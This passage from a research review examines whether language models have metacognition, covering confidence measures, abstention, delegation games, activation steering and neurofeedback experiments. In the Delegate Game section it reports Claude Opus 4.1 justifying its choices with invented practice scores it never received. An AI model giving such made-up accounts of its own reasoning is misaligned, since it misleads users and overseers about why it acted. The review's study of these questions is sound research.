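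The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUC than Mistral on the second (0.80 versus 0.67), but a lower ratio (0.69 versus 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the problem. When they compared different models on the same task, the two measures mostly agreed.

Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio is fully independent of task performance and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. The ratio also depends on correct labels. In the first task, people labelled the sentiment of the sentences, and some of their labels may be debatable. If a model confidently disagrees with a doubtful label, this is scored as poor insight. The models also gave their confidence ratings in the same reply as their answers, so the experiment does not show how they would rate an answer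 on a second look.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.87 for a model's confidence in medical decisions. To test whether confidence merely followed the strength of the evidence in each case, the study accounted for difficulty by adjusting for that strength, missing information and the form of the question. After these adjustments, confidence was still about five points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

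### Caution under risk

The criterion c can show whether a model becomes more careful when a mistake would have serious consequences. Servajean and Servajean repeated their three tasks with prompts that described one of the two answers as high-risk, and compared the results with those from a prompt that mentioned no risk. The model avoids the first answer when c is negative and the second when c is positive.

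GPT-5's criterion, c, shifted in the expected direction on every task. When the model judged speech and writing, c was −0.13 with no stated risk, −1.21 when the first answer was risky and 1.00 when the second was. For an observer with a d' of 2.3, moving c from 0 to 1 would reduce false alarms from about 12% to under 2%, but also hits from about 88% to 56%.

The other two models reacted less. DeepSeek's c on the sentiment task ranged only from 0.14 to 0.31. Telling Mistral that the second answer was risky made no reliable difference on the speech task. Telling DeepSeek that the first answer was risky made no reliable difference on the missing-word task.

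A model could follow such a warning by switching a random share of its answers from the risky option to the safe one. That would lower d', because the model would switch on clear cases as often as on doubtful ones. In 23 of 27 comparisons between risk conditions, d' did not clearly change, which suggests that the models mostly switched their answers on doubtful sentences. GPT-5 was the main exception, with differences in d' of up to 41% on the missing-word task. The experiment does not establish that a model's reported confidence influences these choices.

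### A ranking that two corrections removed

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, which don't have two fixed answers. In another 2026 study, Cacioli applied the ratio to 224,000 answers that four small models gave to factual questions, using average log-probability as confidence. Cacioli has since corrected the study twice, and its original main result no longer holds. That result was that ranking the models by how informative their confidence was gave the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy.

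The first correction concerned the ratio. A question such as "Who wrote Dracula?" doesn't require a choice between two categories, so there are no hits or false alarms from which to calculate d'. A researcher can still measure how far apart the confidence scores of right and wrong answers are, but meta-d' measures the same separation in the same data, so the ratio of the two is close to 1 for any model. Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure from information theory, and at first the reversed ranking remained.

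The second correction was to the program that marked the answers. It compared each one with a list of accepted answers and often rejected correct answers that contained extra words. Mistral-7B was the wordiest of the four models, and the program had understated its accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Cacioli fixed part of the problem and checked the new marks against 1,830 human judgments. Mistral then fell from first to third place in how informative its confidence was.

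Before the fix, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness was −1.00. Afterwards it was −0.80 on the TriviaQA question set and 0.00 on Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) explains how a biased marking program can make a confidence measure look more informative than it is. If the program's mistakes and the confidence measure both depend on answer length, the measure partly predicts those mistakes, which raises its score. In earlier research that the paper describes, token count worked quite well as a confidence measure when the marking depended on length, but came last when it did not.

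Marking errors can also distort calibration, because a model looks overconfident when a program marks wrong a right answer it was sure of. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), an automatic check treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers, and one of the official answers was wrong. Correcting such cases raised accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet, and made both look much better calibrated.

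### An information-based measure

Cacioli's replacement for the ratio asks how much a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right:

meta-I = [H(A) − H(A | C)] / H(A)

Here A records whether the answer is right, C is the confidence, and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits that the deep-thinking ratio also uses. In this case there are only two outcomes, right and wrong. H(A | C) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once the confidence is known.

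Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, so H(A) is 1 bit. Half of its answers have high confidence, and 80% of those are right. The other half have low confidence, and 20% of those are right. In both groups the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so the measure is (1 − 0.72) / 1 = 0.28, which means that knowing the model's confidence removes 28% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The measure ranges from 0, when confidence carries no information about correctness, to 1, when it predicts correctness perfectly.

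Several findings remained after both corrections:

- The measure differed between models by a factor of almost two, and Gemma-2 had the least informative confidence on both sets of questions.
- Confidence was least informative about science and technology for all four models. For one of them, Llama-3-Instruct, the measure was 0.14 in this subject and 0.35 in sport.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random, lowered accuracy but hardly changed the measure in three of the four models.

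The measure also predicted how much accuracy a user would gain by keeping only the half of the answers with the highest confidence. Discarding the other half raised the accuracy of Llama-3-Base by 26 points, from 47.8% to 74.0%, and that of Gemma-2 by 17 points, from 62.7% to 80.1%. The four models ranked in the same order by gain as by the measure, though this would happen by chance one time in 24.

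The new measure allows for how often a model is right, but it doesn't compare the model's confidence with the evidence it had for its answers, as meta-d' / d' is meant to do. It is therefore closer to a measure of sensitivity than of efficiency, and can't fully replace the ratio. In Cacioli's data, it ranked the models in the same order as the AUC. The marking problem also remains. People checked a further sample of the answers that the corrected program still rejects and judged 18.4% of them to be right. This rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

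*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) also drops the ratio for open questions. It asks a model whether it knows the answer to a question, and separately asks it the question. It then applies the formula for d' to the replies, counting "yes" as a hit if the model's answer is right and as a false alarm if it is wrong. This avoids dividing by a doubtful d', but models that are better at the task will tend to score higher.

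### Other studies that used the ratio or the marking program

Servajean and Servajean avoided both of Cacioli's problems because their tasks have two fixed answers and a true d'. Several other papers are more vulnerable to these problems.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, which Cacioli wrote before the corrections, relies on the same kind of marking, though it does not use the ratio. A human check of 1,200 marks found that the program missed 30.1% of right answers. Cacioli argued that this would not change the order of the results, because a model's answers are equally wordy at every temperature. That may hold when comparing a model with itself, but not when comparing a wordy model with a concise one. The paper concludes from a variant of d' that Mistral separates right from wrong answers better than Llama-3-Instruct, even though its own AUC figures are higher for Llama (0.77) than for Mistral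 (0.71).

Later papers also repeated the reversed ranking. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) mentions it as background. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) uses it as independent support for a similar claim about 20 other models, which could withdraw each answer after giving it. The claim is that the more accurate models were worse at selectively withdrawing their mistakes. This experiment uses neither the ratio nor the faulty program, so its data are unaffected, but the claim has lost its independent support. The data also don't show much of a reversal, because the correlation between accuracy and selective withdrawal was 0.16, and a reversal would need a strongly negative one.

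A further experiment ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 questions at two levels of numerical precision and calculated the ratio for each subject. Moving to the higher precision raised the ratio for arts and literature from 0.61 to 1.54 and lowered the ratio for geography from 1.21 to 0.80. The order of the subjects by AUC did not change. One would expect such swings if the ratio for open questions is mostly noise around 1.

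Cacioli's objection seems to apply to Dai and Wang as well. They report ratios from 0.62 for a small Qwen3 model to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. They recommend asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, which raised the ratio for every model, including GPT-5.2, where it reached 0.95. But they define both d' and meta-d' by the confidence of right and wrong answers, changing only the cut-off for "high" confidence. If confidence followed the bell curves that the theory assumes, every cut-off would give the same value, so every ratio would be 1.

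Dividing each model's meta-d' by its ratio of meta-d' to d' gives a d' between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. Because d' is nearly constant, the ratio barely corrects for differences in accuracy and mainly repeats meta-d'.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 78% of the time overall and 79% of the time when it gave its usual rating of 100, so that rating was almost no help in predicting whether an answer was right. If these averages held on each benchmark, its AUC could not exceed 0.57, but the paper lists 0.79. The finding that models mostly use a few round numbers as ratings does not depend on either measure, since it requires only counting the ratings.

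## Whether models use confidence when they decline to answer

Researchers can often tell from a model's token probabilities which of its answers are likely to be wrong, but the model itself may not use this information. In Nelson and Narens's account, metacognition requires control as well as monitoring, so a signal that only researchers use does not qualify.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Steering the model with the difference between the two groups' average activations reduced refusals instead of increasing them. The model may use the same information in another form, but a signal that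 a probe can easily read does not necessarily drive behaviour.

### Letting the subject skip the test

Animals can't report how confident they are, so psychologists give them tests with easy and hard trials and let them skip some. An animal that mostly skips the trials it would have got wrong seems to be using a signal of its own uncertainty, although researchers dispute whether this requires metacognition.

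*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a confidence task for rats. A rat smells a mixture of odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then waits for a reward that arrives after a variable delay, or gives up and starts a new trial. A rat that is sure of its choice has more reason to wait.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues adapted this design into a four-phase study of language models. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, none of them as reasoning models, and excluded a Llama model that declined only 4% of the questions.

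In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and could not decline. The researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave the chosen option, after rescaling it to match the model's accuracy on 1,000 other questions. In a separate prompt, they also showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

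In the second phase, the models were given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt falsely stated that some questions might have no correct answer, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

| Model | Correct when it had to answer | Abstained | Correct among the answers it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
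| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

The last column is calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers, although the paper's text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma and Qwen. Skipping questions at random would have left accuracy unchanged, so the models were somewhat selective, but the gains are small for the number of questions they skipped.

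### The implied threshold

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence from the first phase predicted abstention in the second. They used a logistic model, which converts a weighted sum into a probability:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁C + b₂D)))

C is the confidence, and D is the share of 20 runs, with the options in different orders, in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly. With confidence as the only predictor, the fitted values for GPT-4o are b₀ = 2.75 and b₁ = −4.87. GPT-4o would therefore abstain 78% of the time at a confidence of 30%, and 16% at 90%.

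The implied threshold is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. Without D, it equals −b₀/b₁, or 56% for GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues report 77%, which seems to come from a regression with more predictors. They report thresholds of 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek.

A model could also skip questions because they look hard or concern an obscure topic. The researchers therefore added predictors for each question's difficulty, its content, and how closely Wikipedia text matched it. In GPT-4o, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor.

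This is good evidence that confidence matters more than the alternatives measured, but the controls are incomplete. The ten numbers that represented a question's content captured only 23% of the variation in the full representation, so the analysis could have missed a rule of thumb about topics. All the predictors together had a pseudo-R² of only 0.139, where 0 is no better than assuming the average abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction.

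### Steering and the problem of circularity

The third phase used activation steering to test whether confidence causes abstention. It needed access to activations, so the researchers used only Gemma. They took activations from the end of the prompt in the second phase, when abstaining was an option, and sorted the questions by a margin:

m = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining)

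They kept only questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They chose 25 from those with the highest margins and 25 from those with the lowest, balanced so that neither group favoured one option number. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations.

On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, as one would expect if the latter made it answer questions it would otherwise have skipped.

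The vector may carry a tendency to abstain as well as confidence. In the high-margin group, the average probabilities were 64% for the best answer and 12% for abstaining. In the low-margin group, these averages were 29% and 27%, so Gemma was close to abstaining on those questions. Steering towards that state could raise abstention even if the vector carried no information about whether an answer was likely to be right. Kumaran and colleagues chose a context that allowed abstention because they wanted the confidence signal that the model uses in that situation.

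They also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they defined the shift in confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever "abstain" became more probable than the best answer.

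If steering lowers the best answer from 40% to 30% and raises "abstain" from 25% to 35%, the gap between them shifts by −20 points and the model abstains. A vector that only made the token "5" (the number of the abstain option) more likely would produce the same pattern. The 67% therefore adds little evidence that the vector represents confidence.

Kumaran's follow-up study avoids part of this problem. Using the newer Gemma 4 31B, it built one vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probabilities. Both used activations recorded just after the model had answered, before any prompt mentioned abstaining. The study then removed what the two vectors had in common. Steering towards low stated confidence with what remained of the first vector still increased abstention. Steering towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect,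 perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

This is better causal evidence, although it comes from the same lead researcher and a single model. A probe on those early activations had an AUC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain, but only 0.66 for predicting whether its answer was right. Kumaran concludes that this "confidence" state represents readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of its correctness.

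### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but its first-phase confidence in each answer had about as large an effect on whether it abstained. The standardised effects were 1.09 for confidence and 1.03 for the threshold.

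GPT-4o did not follow the instruction accurately, though. If it had, it would have answered at 80% confidence until the threshold passed 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. One extra point of confidence offset 1.80 points of threshold in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma, where the ideal is 1.

With the original instruction, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's response to the threshold therefore partly reflects how they chose the prompt.

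The researchers used confidence from the first phase because the instruction had already affected the option probabilities from the fourth phase, which they call "post-decisional". The same concern applies to the steering vector and the mediation analysis, because both used probabilities measured while the model could abstain.

### An evaluation or a by-product

Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. Yet it improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, difficulty and question content. Token probabilities also improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for stated confidence, so each measure contained information about abstention that the other lacked.

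Kumaran and colleagues infer that abstention depends on an internal state that both measures only partly capture. They link stated confidence to a second-order process, in which the model evaluates an answer as well as registering how strongly the evidence favoured it. They say their results are consistent with this interpretation but do not establish it.

On a rival view, confidence is a by-product of producing the answer. When a model recalls a fact clearly, one option gets a high probability. When its recall is less clear, the probabilities are more even, and "abstain" can become the most likely option without a second process that inspects the first. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly notes that first-order evidence alone can produce a correlation between confidence and accuracy. A survey of metacognition in language models by Liu and colleagues also describes a more sceptical view,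 that apparent metacognition comes from reproducing patterns in the training data.

The by-product view explains the role of token probabilities well, but it has more difficulty with stated confidence, which predicts abstention even after accounting for those probabilities. This may be because some questions prompt cautious language in general, which lowers the stated rating and makes "abstain" more likely without the model having evaluated its answer.

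Kumaran's follow-up provides some support for this. It removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder predicted abstention with a median AUC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). If this extra information came from a second process that detects errors, it should have helped identify wrong answers. The result weakens the earlier suggestion by Kumaran and colleagues that models can detect errors using information beyond their token probabilities.

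The follow-up also tested four reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash, on four question sets. In 15 of the 16 combinations, stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUC of 0.16. Some of this difference is expected if a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, because a rating always predicts a decision based on it better than it predicts correctness. The analysis of what remains after removing the effect of token probabilities is therefore more informative.

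A model's confidence may also reflect the question more than the model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared stated confidence across models and found that, on factual questions, a single shared factor explained most of the variation. The relationship between confidence and performance collapsed when the researchers removed the questions that all the models agreed on.

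### The Delegate Game

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Ackerman (2025) also started from the animal experiments but avoided confidence ratings, because a model can learn from human text how confident people tend to sound about a topic. Ackerman instead designed two games in which a model has to act on what it knows.

In the Delegate Game, the model has a teammate and tries to help the team get as many questions right as possible. It first sees 50 practice questions and whether the teammate answered each one correctly. It then either answers each new question itself or delegates it to the teammate. A model that uses its own confidence should answer the questions it can get right and delegate the others.

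Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on science questions and obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. The main measure was the correlation between answering a question correctly in an earlier test and choosing to answer it in the game. The analysis controlled for clues that a question might be hard, such as its topic, length and human difficulty rating. For some models, it also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

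Many models had positive correlations, and newer models generally did better, but the highest correlation was only 0.3. Correctness is a noisy measure of confidence, so Ackerman also used the spread of the model's token probabilities in the earlier test. With this measure, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

One version of the game tests the by-product view. When a model can either write an answer or delegate, it might answer only because its answer token is more probable than the token for delegating. Ackerman therefore had some models choose only between "answer" and "delegate", and asked for the answer later. The effect shrank but generally remained, so this difference in probability can't explain all of it, although the model might still work out an answer internally before deciding.

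Ackerman calls the metacognition limited because models often relied at least as much on clues in the question as on their own uncertainty. Several also used these clues badly, delegating more often when the answer was a number even though they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

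Some of the failures may have had little to do with confidence. OpenAI's models, for example, were usually reluctant to delegate even to a better teammate. Claude Opus 4.1 had received no feedback on its own answers, but it sometimes explained its choices with invented scores, claiming 22% on the practice questions in one explanation and 64% in another.

The controls can't exclude every alternative explanation. A model that had learned it was weak at chemistry could delegate chemistry questions without using any signal of its confidence on the current question. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) compares this self-knowledge to that of an outside observer who has watched the model's performance, and distinguishes it from reading how concentrated the model's beliefs are about the current question.

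### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and a message that its previous answer was wrong, which may not be true. It has to give a different answer without seeing the previous one. To do so reliably, it must work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt is different. In a control version, the message said that the previous response had been "lost in transmission". Ackerman calculated:

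score = (changes after "wrong" − changes after "lost") / (1 − changes after "lost")

If a model changes 20% of its answers after "lost" and 60% after "wrong", its score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The best models scored roughly 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

A model could also raise its score by guessing, choosing an implausible option or answering more erratically, so Ackerman checked for each of these. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 passed all the checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. When these models changed an answer, they chose their original second choice more often than chance, and their token probabilities were no more spread out than before.

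Models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at first, whereas a person who could predict their own answer would find it easiest to avoid one they were sure of. The models behaved more as if the message made their first choice slightly less likely, which let a close second choice replace it. Such a mechanism would use information about the model's likely answer, but it would be much simpler than a person imagining what they would say.

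The two games also gave different results for the same models, so knowing whether one can answer a question and anticipating the answer may be separate abilities. When Grok 3 delegated a question, it sometimes mentioned what it would have answered, often correctly, but it failed to change its answers to the same questions in the Second Chance Game.

### Newer models and the cost of mistakes

A model that uses its confidence well should decline more often when mistakes are expensive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by awarding one point for a right answer, none for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. If c is the probability of being right, answering is worthwhile when:

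c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer if it is at least 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 it needs 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it needs 99%.

The ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never declined, whatever the penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, but its decisions matched the rule only 19% of the time. Telling models explicitly to use their confidence made almost no difference.

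Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence, and every model's score on these questions improved. They take this as evidence that the models had useful information but failed to use it. But every score was still below zero, so a model that declined every question would have done better. Most of the gain could have come from answering fewer questions. The experiment is stronger evidence that the models ignored the penalty than that their confidence was informative.

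Wang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, whose models did respond to thresholds. But Kumaran and colleagues gave their models the threshold directly, while Wang and colleagues' models had to derive it from a penalty. Wording also matters. In Servajean and Servajean's experiment, GPT-5 became more cautious when the prompt described one answer as high-risk.

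Newer models differed widely in which answers they withdrew in Cacioli's experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones, and GPT-5.4 did so 28 points more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers and was no more likely to withdraw the wrong ones. DeepSeek's R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers even though nearly all of them were right. Cacioli tested each model only once, so small differences between models mean little.

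In a further test, the models could ask for a hint before answering. A right answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, so asking made sense only if the model's chance of being right without a hint was below 50%. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6% of these questions directly. Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers but do not regulate their approach. The scoring may instead explain the result for Sonnet 4.6, which earned 91% of the available credit and so had little reason to ask.

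Training may improve these decisions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied models that had to make a decision themselves or pass it to someone else. Describing the downsides of each option in the prompt had no effect on its own, but it helped reasoning models when they were also allowed extended thinking. Training a model on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty and these downsides worked best. The trained model made nearly optimal decisions, even in subject areas outside that training.

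## Whether models can read and change their own activations

A model that declines questions it would get wrong may still be unable to report on its activations or change them on purpose. Researchers have also tested for these two abilities. The main difficulty is that a model can often infer the correct report from the text it has read. A convincing test has to show privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer of the same inputs and outputs could not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives the example of hunger. People know that they are hungry without observing themselves, while everyone else has to infer it from their faces, their words or a medical measurement.

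### Inferring the temperature from a sentence

One dispute about privileged access concerns a model's temperature, or randomness setting. The program divides each token's score by the temperature T before it converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% at 1.5. Temperature is applied after the last layer, so the network never receives it as an input.

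Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, found that Google's Gemini could sometimes report whether its temperature was high or low. When they asked for its temperature directly, Gemini usually replied that it had no such setting. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At 0.5, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", pointed out the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH".

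Comșa and Shanahan count Gemini's report of its temperature as introspection in a minimal sense, because the report was accurate and the temperature helped cause it. They did not measure how often Gemini was right. They do not count Gemini's explanation of how it wrote a poem as introspection. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do, so it was probably imitating what human writers say about their work.

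Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too generous. Suppose a researcher takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she reads it and says she has a fever, her report is accurate and her body temperature caused it, but she has not introspected. For a report to count as introspection, Song and colleagues require a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

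Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with two GPT and two Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2, and asked for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They then asked other models to judge the temperature from the request and the sentence alone. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging each other's.

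No model did better than chance in this comparison, which suggests that these models had no privileged access to the temperature. The comparison does not show that an outsider can infer the temperature from the text. In principle, a model could have some advantage over an outsider, because it computes its own probabilities for each token and could detect that a sentence contains tokens to which it had assigned low probability. This would be harder for an outside model, whose probabilities differ.

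### Neurofeedback in people

Psychologists can use neurofeedback to test whether people can control an internal state that nobody has described to them. A device measures a person's brain activity and shows them a score based on it, which they try to change.

Aoki and colleagues describe a typical experiment. The participant looks at a face and a circle, and has to make the circle as large as possible. A scanner records her brain activity, and a classifier converts the recording into a score that sets the size of the circle. The researchers trained the classifier to predict how much people like a face, but they don't tell her this. She learns by trial and error to produce activity that enlarges the circle. The researchers then test whether she finds previously neutral faces more attractive.

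The face stays the same throughout a trial, so the participant can't raise the score by looking at something nicer. Researchers have used neurofeedback to reduce fear and relieve symptoms of depression, and in one study people learned to control the firing of a single neuron.

### Labels made from activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used sentences about moral and immoral acts, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her. For each sentence, they averaged the activations at one layer over all L tokens and measured how far the average pointed in a chosen direction v:

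score = v · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, with three activations instead of thousands, an average of (2, 1, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0, −0.8) give a score of 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. The researchers labeled high-scoring sentences 1 and low-scoring sentences 0.

The model had three tasks, each after a series of labelled examples:

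- **Reporting:** predict the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control:** write a sentence that earns a given label.
- **Implicit control:** shift its activations towards a given label while processing a sentence that the researchers have chosen.

One of the directions separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict the morality labels fastest and most accurately. It did less well on the components with the most variation, and worst on those with little variation. The morality direction was also the easiest to influence in the control tasks. The effects were much smaller when the model could not write its own sentence. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control a small part of their activations, which the researchers call a "metacognitive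 space".

A meaningful direction would be easiest for a simpler reason. From enough examples, a model can learn that kind acts have one label and cruel acts the other. It can then label a new sentence, or write a suitable one, by judging the morality of the text, as an outsider could. It can't use a rule like this when the direction has no clear meaning.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this explanation by shuffling the morality labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was unrelated to morality but still gave every sentence a definite score, which a model with access to its activations could in principle report. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

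They also trained a simple classifier on the tokens' representations before the first layer, where context has not yet influenced them. The classifier predicted the labels derived from principal components at least as well as the model did. Success at the task is therefore not evidence of privileged access, although the model may have relied on different cues from the classifier.

### Repeating the same sentence

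In the implicit control task, researchers choose the sentence for the model, but this does not fully solve the problem. Aoki and colleagues point out that a model that has read labelled examples of kind acts may be preparing to write about kindness. Its activations could reflect this plan even after the researchers insert a different sentence.

The researchers therefore removed the labelled examples, which brought the setup closer to the experiments on people. They told the model to maximise a score while repeating one sentence, which took the place of the face. After each repetition, they applied a probe for sentiment, morality or truth to the model's activations and showed the model only a score from 0 to 100. With p as the probe's probability that the sentence is positive, the score was 100p in sessions that rewarded positive activations and 100 − 100p in sessions that rewarded negative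 ones. In a third group of sessions, the scores were random. Each session had 50 rounds, and the researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models on about 250 sentences from each of three collections.

If a model controlled its activations, p should have risen when the score rewarded positive activations and fallen when it rewarded negative ones. In the sentiment experiments, p tended to rise in all three groups, including the one with random scores. Aoki and colleagues therefore compared the final rounds of the two rewarded groups. They ran 120 tests, half on the probe's output and half on the model's answer when asked whether the sentence was positive or negative. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of the tests.

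The 45 effects are too many to dismiss as chance, since the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But the results were inconsistent across models. Qwen3-8B had 19 effects in 30 tests, while the larger Qwen3-32B had only six in 30. All the effects were small, less than half a standard deviation.

Some of the significant results may not involve control. A sentence with a p of 0.7 earns 70 points when the score rewards positive activations and 30 when it rewards negative ones. A series of high scores resembles praise and could itself make the activations more positive, while a series of low scores could make them more negative. For sentences that start on the positive side, these shifts would look like control. More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment experiments, which is consistent with this explanation.

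### Letting another model write the sentences

Aoki and colleagues' results don't establish why models succeeded when they could write their own sentences. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) investigated this by having a second model write the sentences. The second model saw a score computed from the first model's activations and tried to raise or lower it over 20 rounds. If privileged access to its own activations helps, a model should move its own score further than another equally skilled model can.

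The researchers used 42 scores. A few measured something meaningful, such as sentiment, but the researchers designed most of them to be hard to guess from the text. One group of scores, for example, measured how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. The researchers scaled each score so that the median sentence in a reference set got 50 and nearly all the sentences fell within a range of 100 points. For comparison, they also ran sessions with random scores.

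Five models took turns in both roles, in every combination. Some writers are better than others, and some models' scores are easier to move, so the researchers estimated both effects from the pairs of different models:

expected change = average change + writer's skill + ease of moving the score

Suppose the average change is 6 points, a model's sentences move scores by 10 points more than average, and sentences in general move that model's own score by 2 points more than average. We would then expect the model to move its own score by 18 points. If it moved its score by 24 points, the extra 6 would suggest that access to its own activations had helped.

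By the last round, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points on average and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three models had moved theirs by less than one. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model did significantly better on its own scores than expected. Gemma and Qwen also didn't seem to achieve much by changing how they processed sentences, because their scores did not move when a Mistral or OLMo model wrote the sentences. They had mostly learned from the conversation which sentences worked, even though the scores were hard to guess.

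Baldelli and colleagues then made each model repeat a fixed sentence, as Aoki and colleagues had done, and compared sessions in which they asked for a higher score with sessions in which they asked for a lower one. After 30 rounds, the difference was 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B and at most 0.2 for the other seven models. The effect in the two Qwen models appeared within a few rounds and lasted. Gemma's appeared only near the end, and only when the instructions explained how the score worked.

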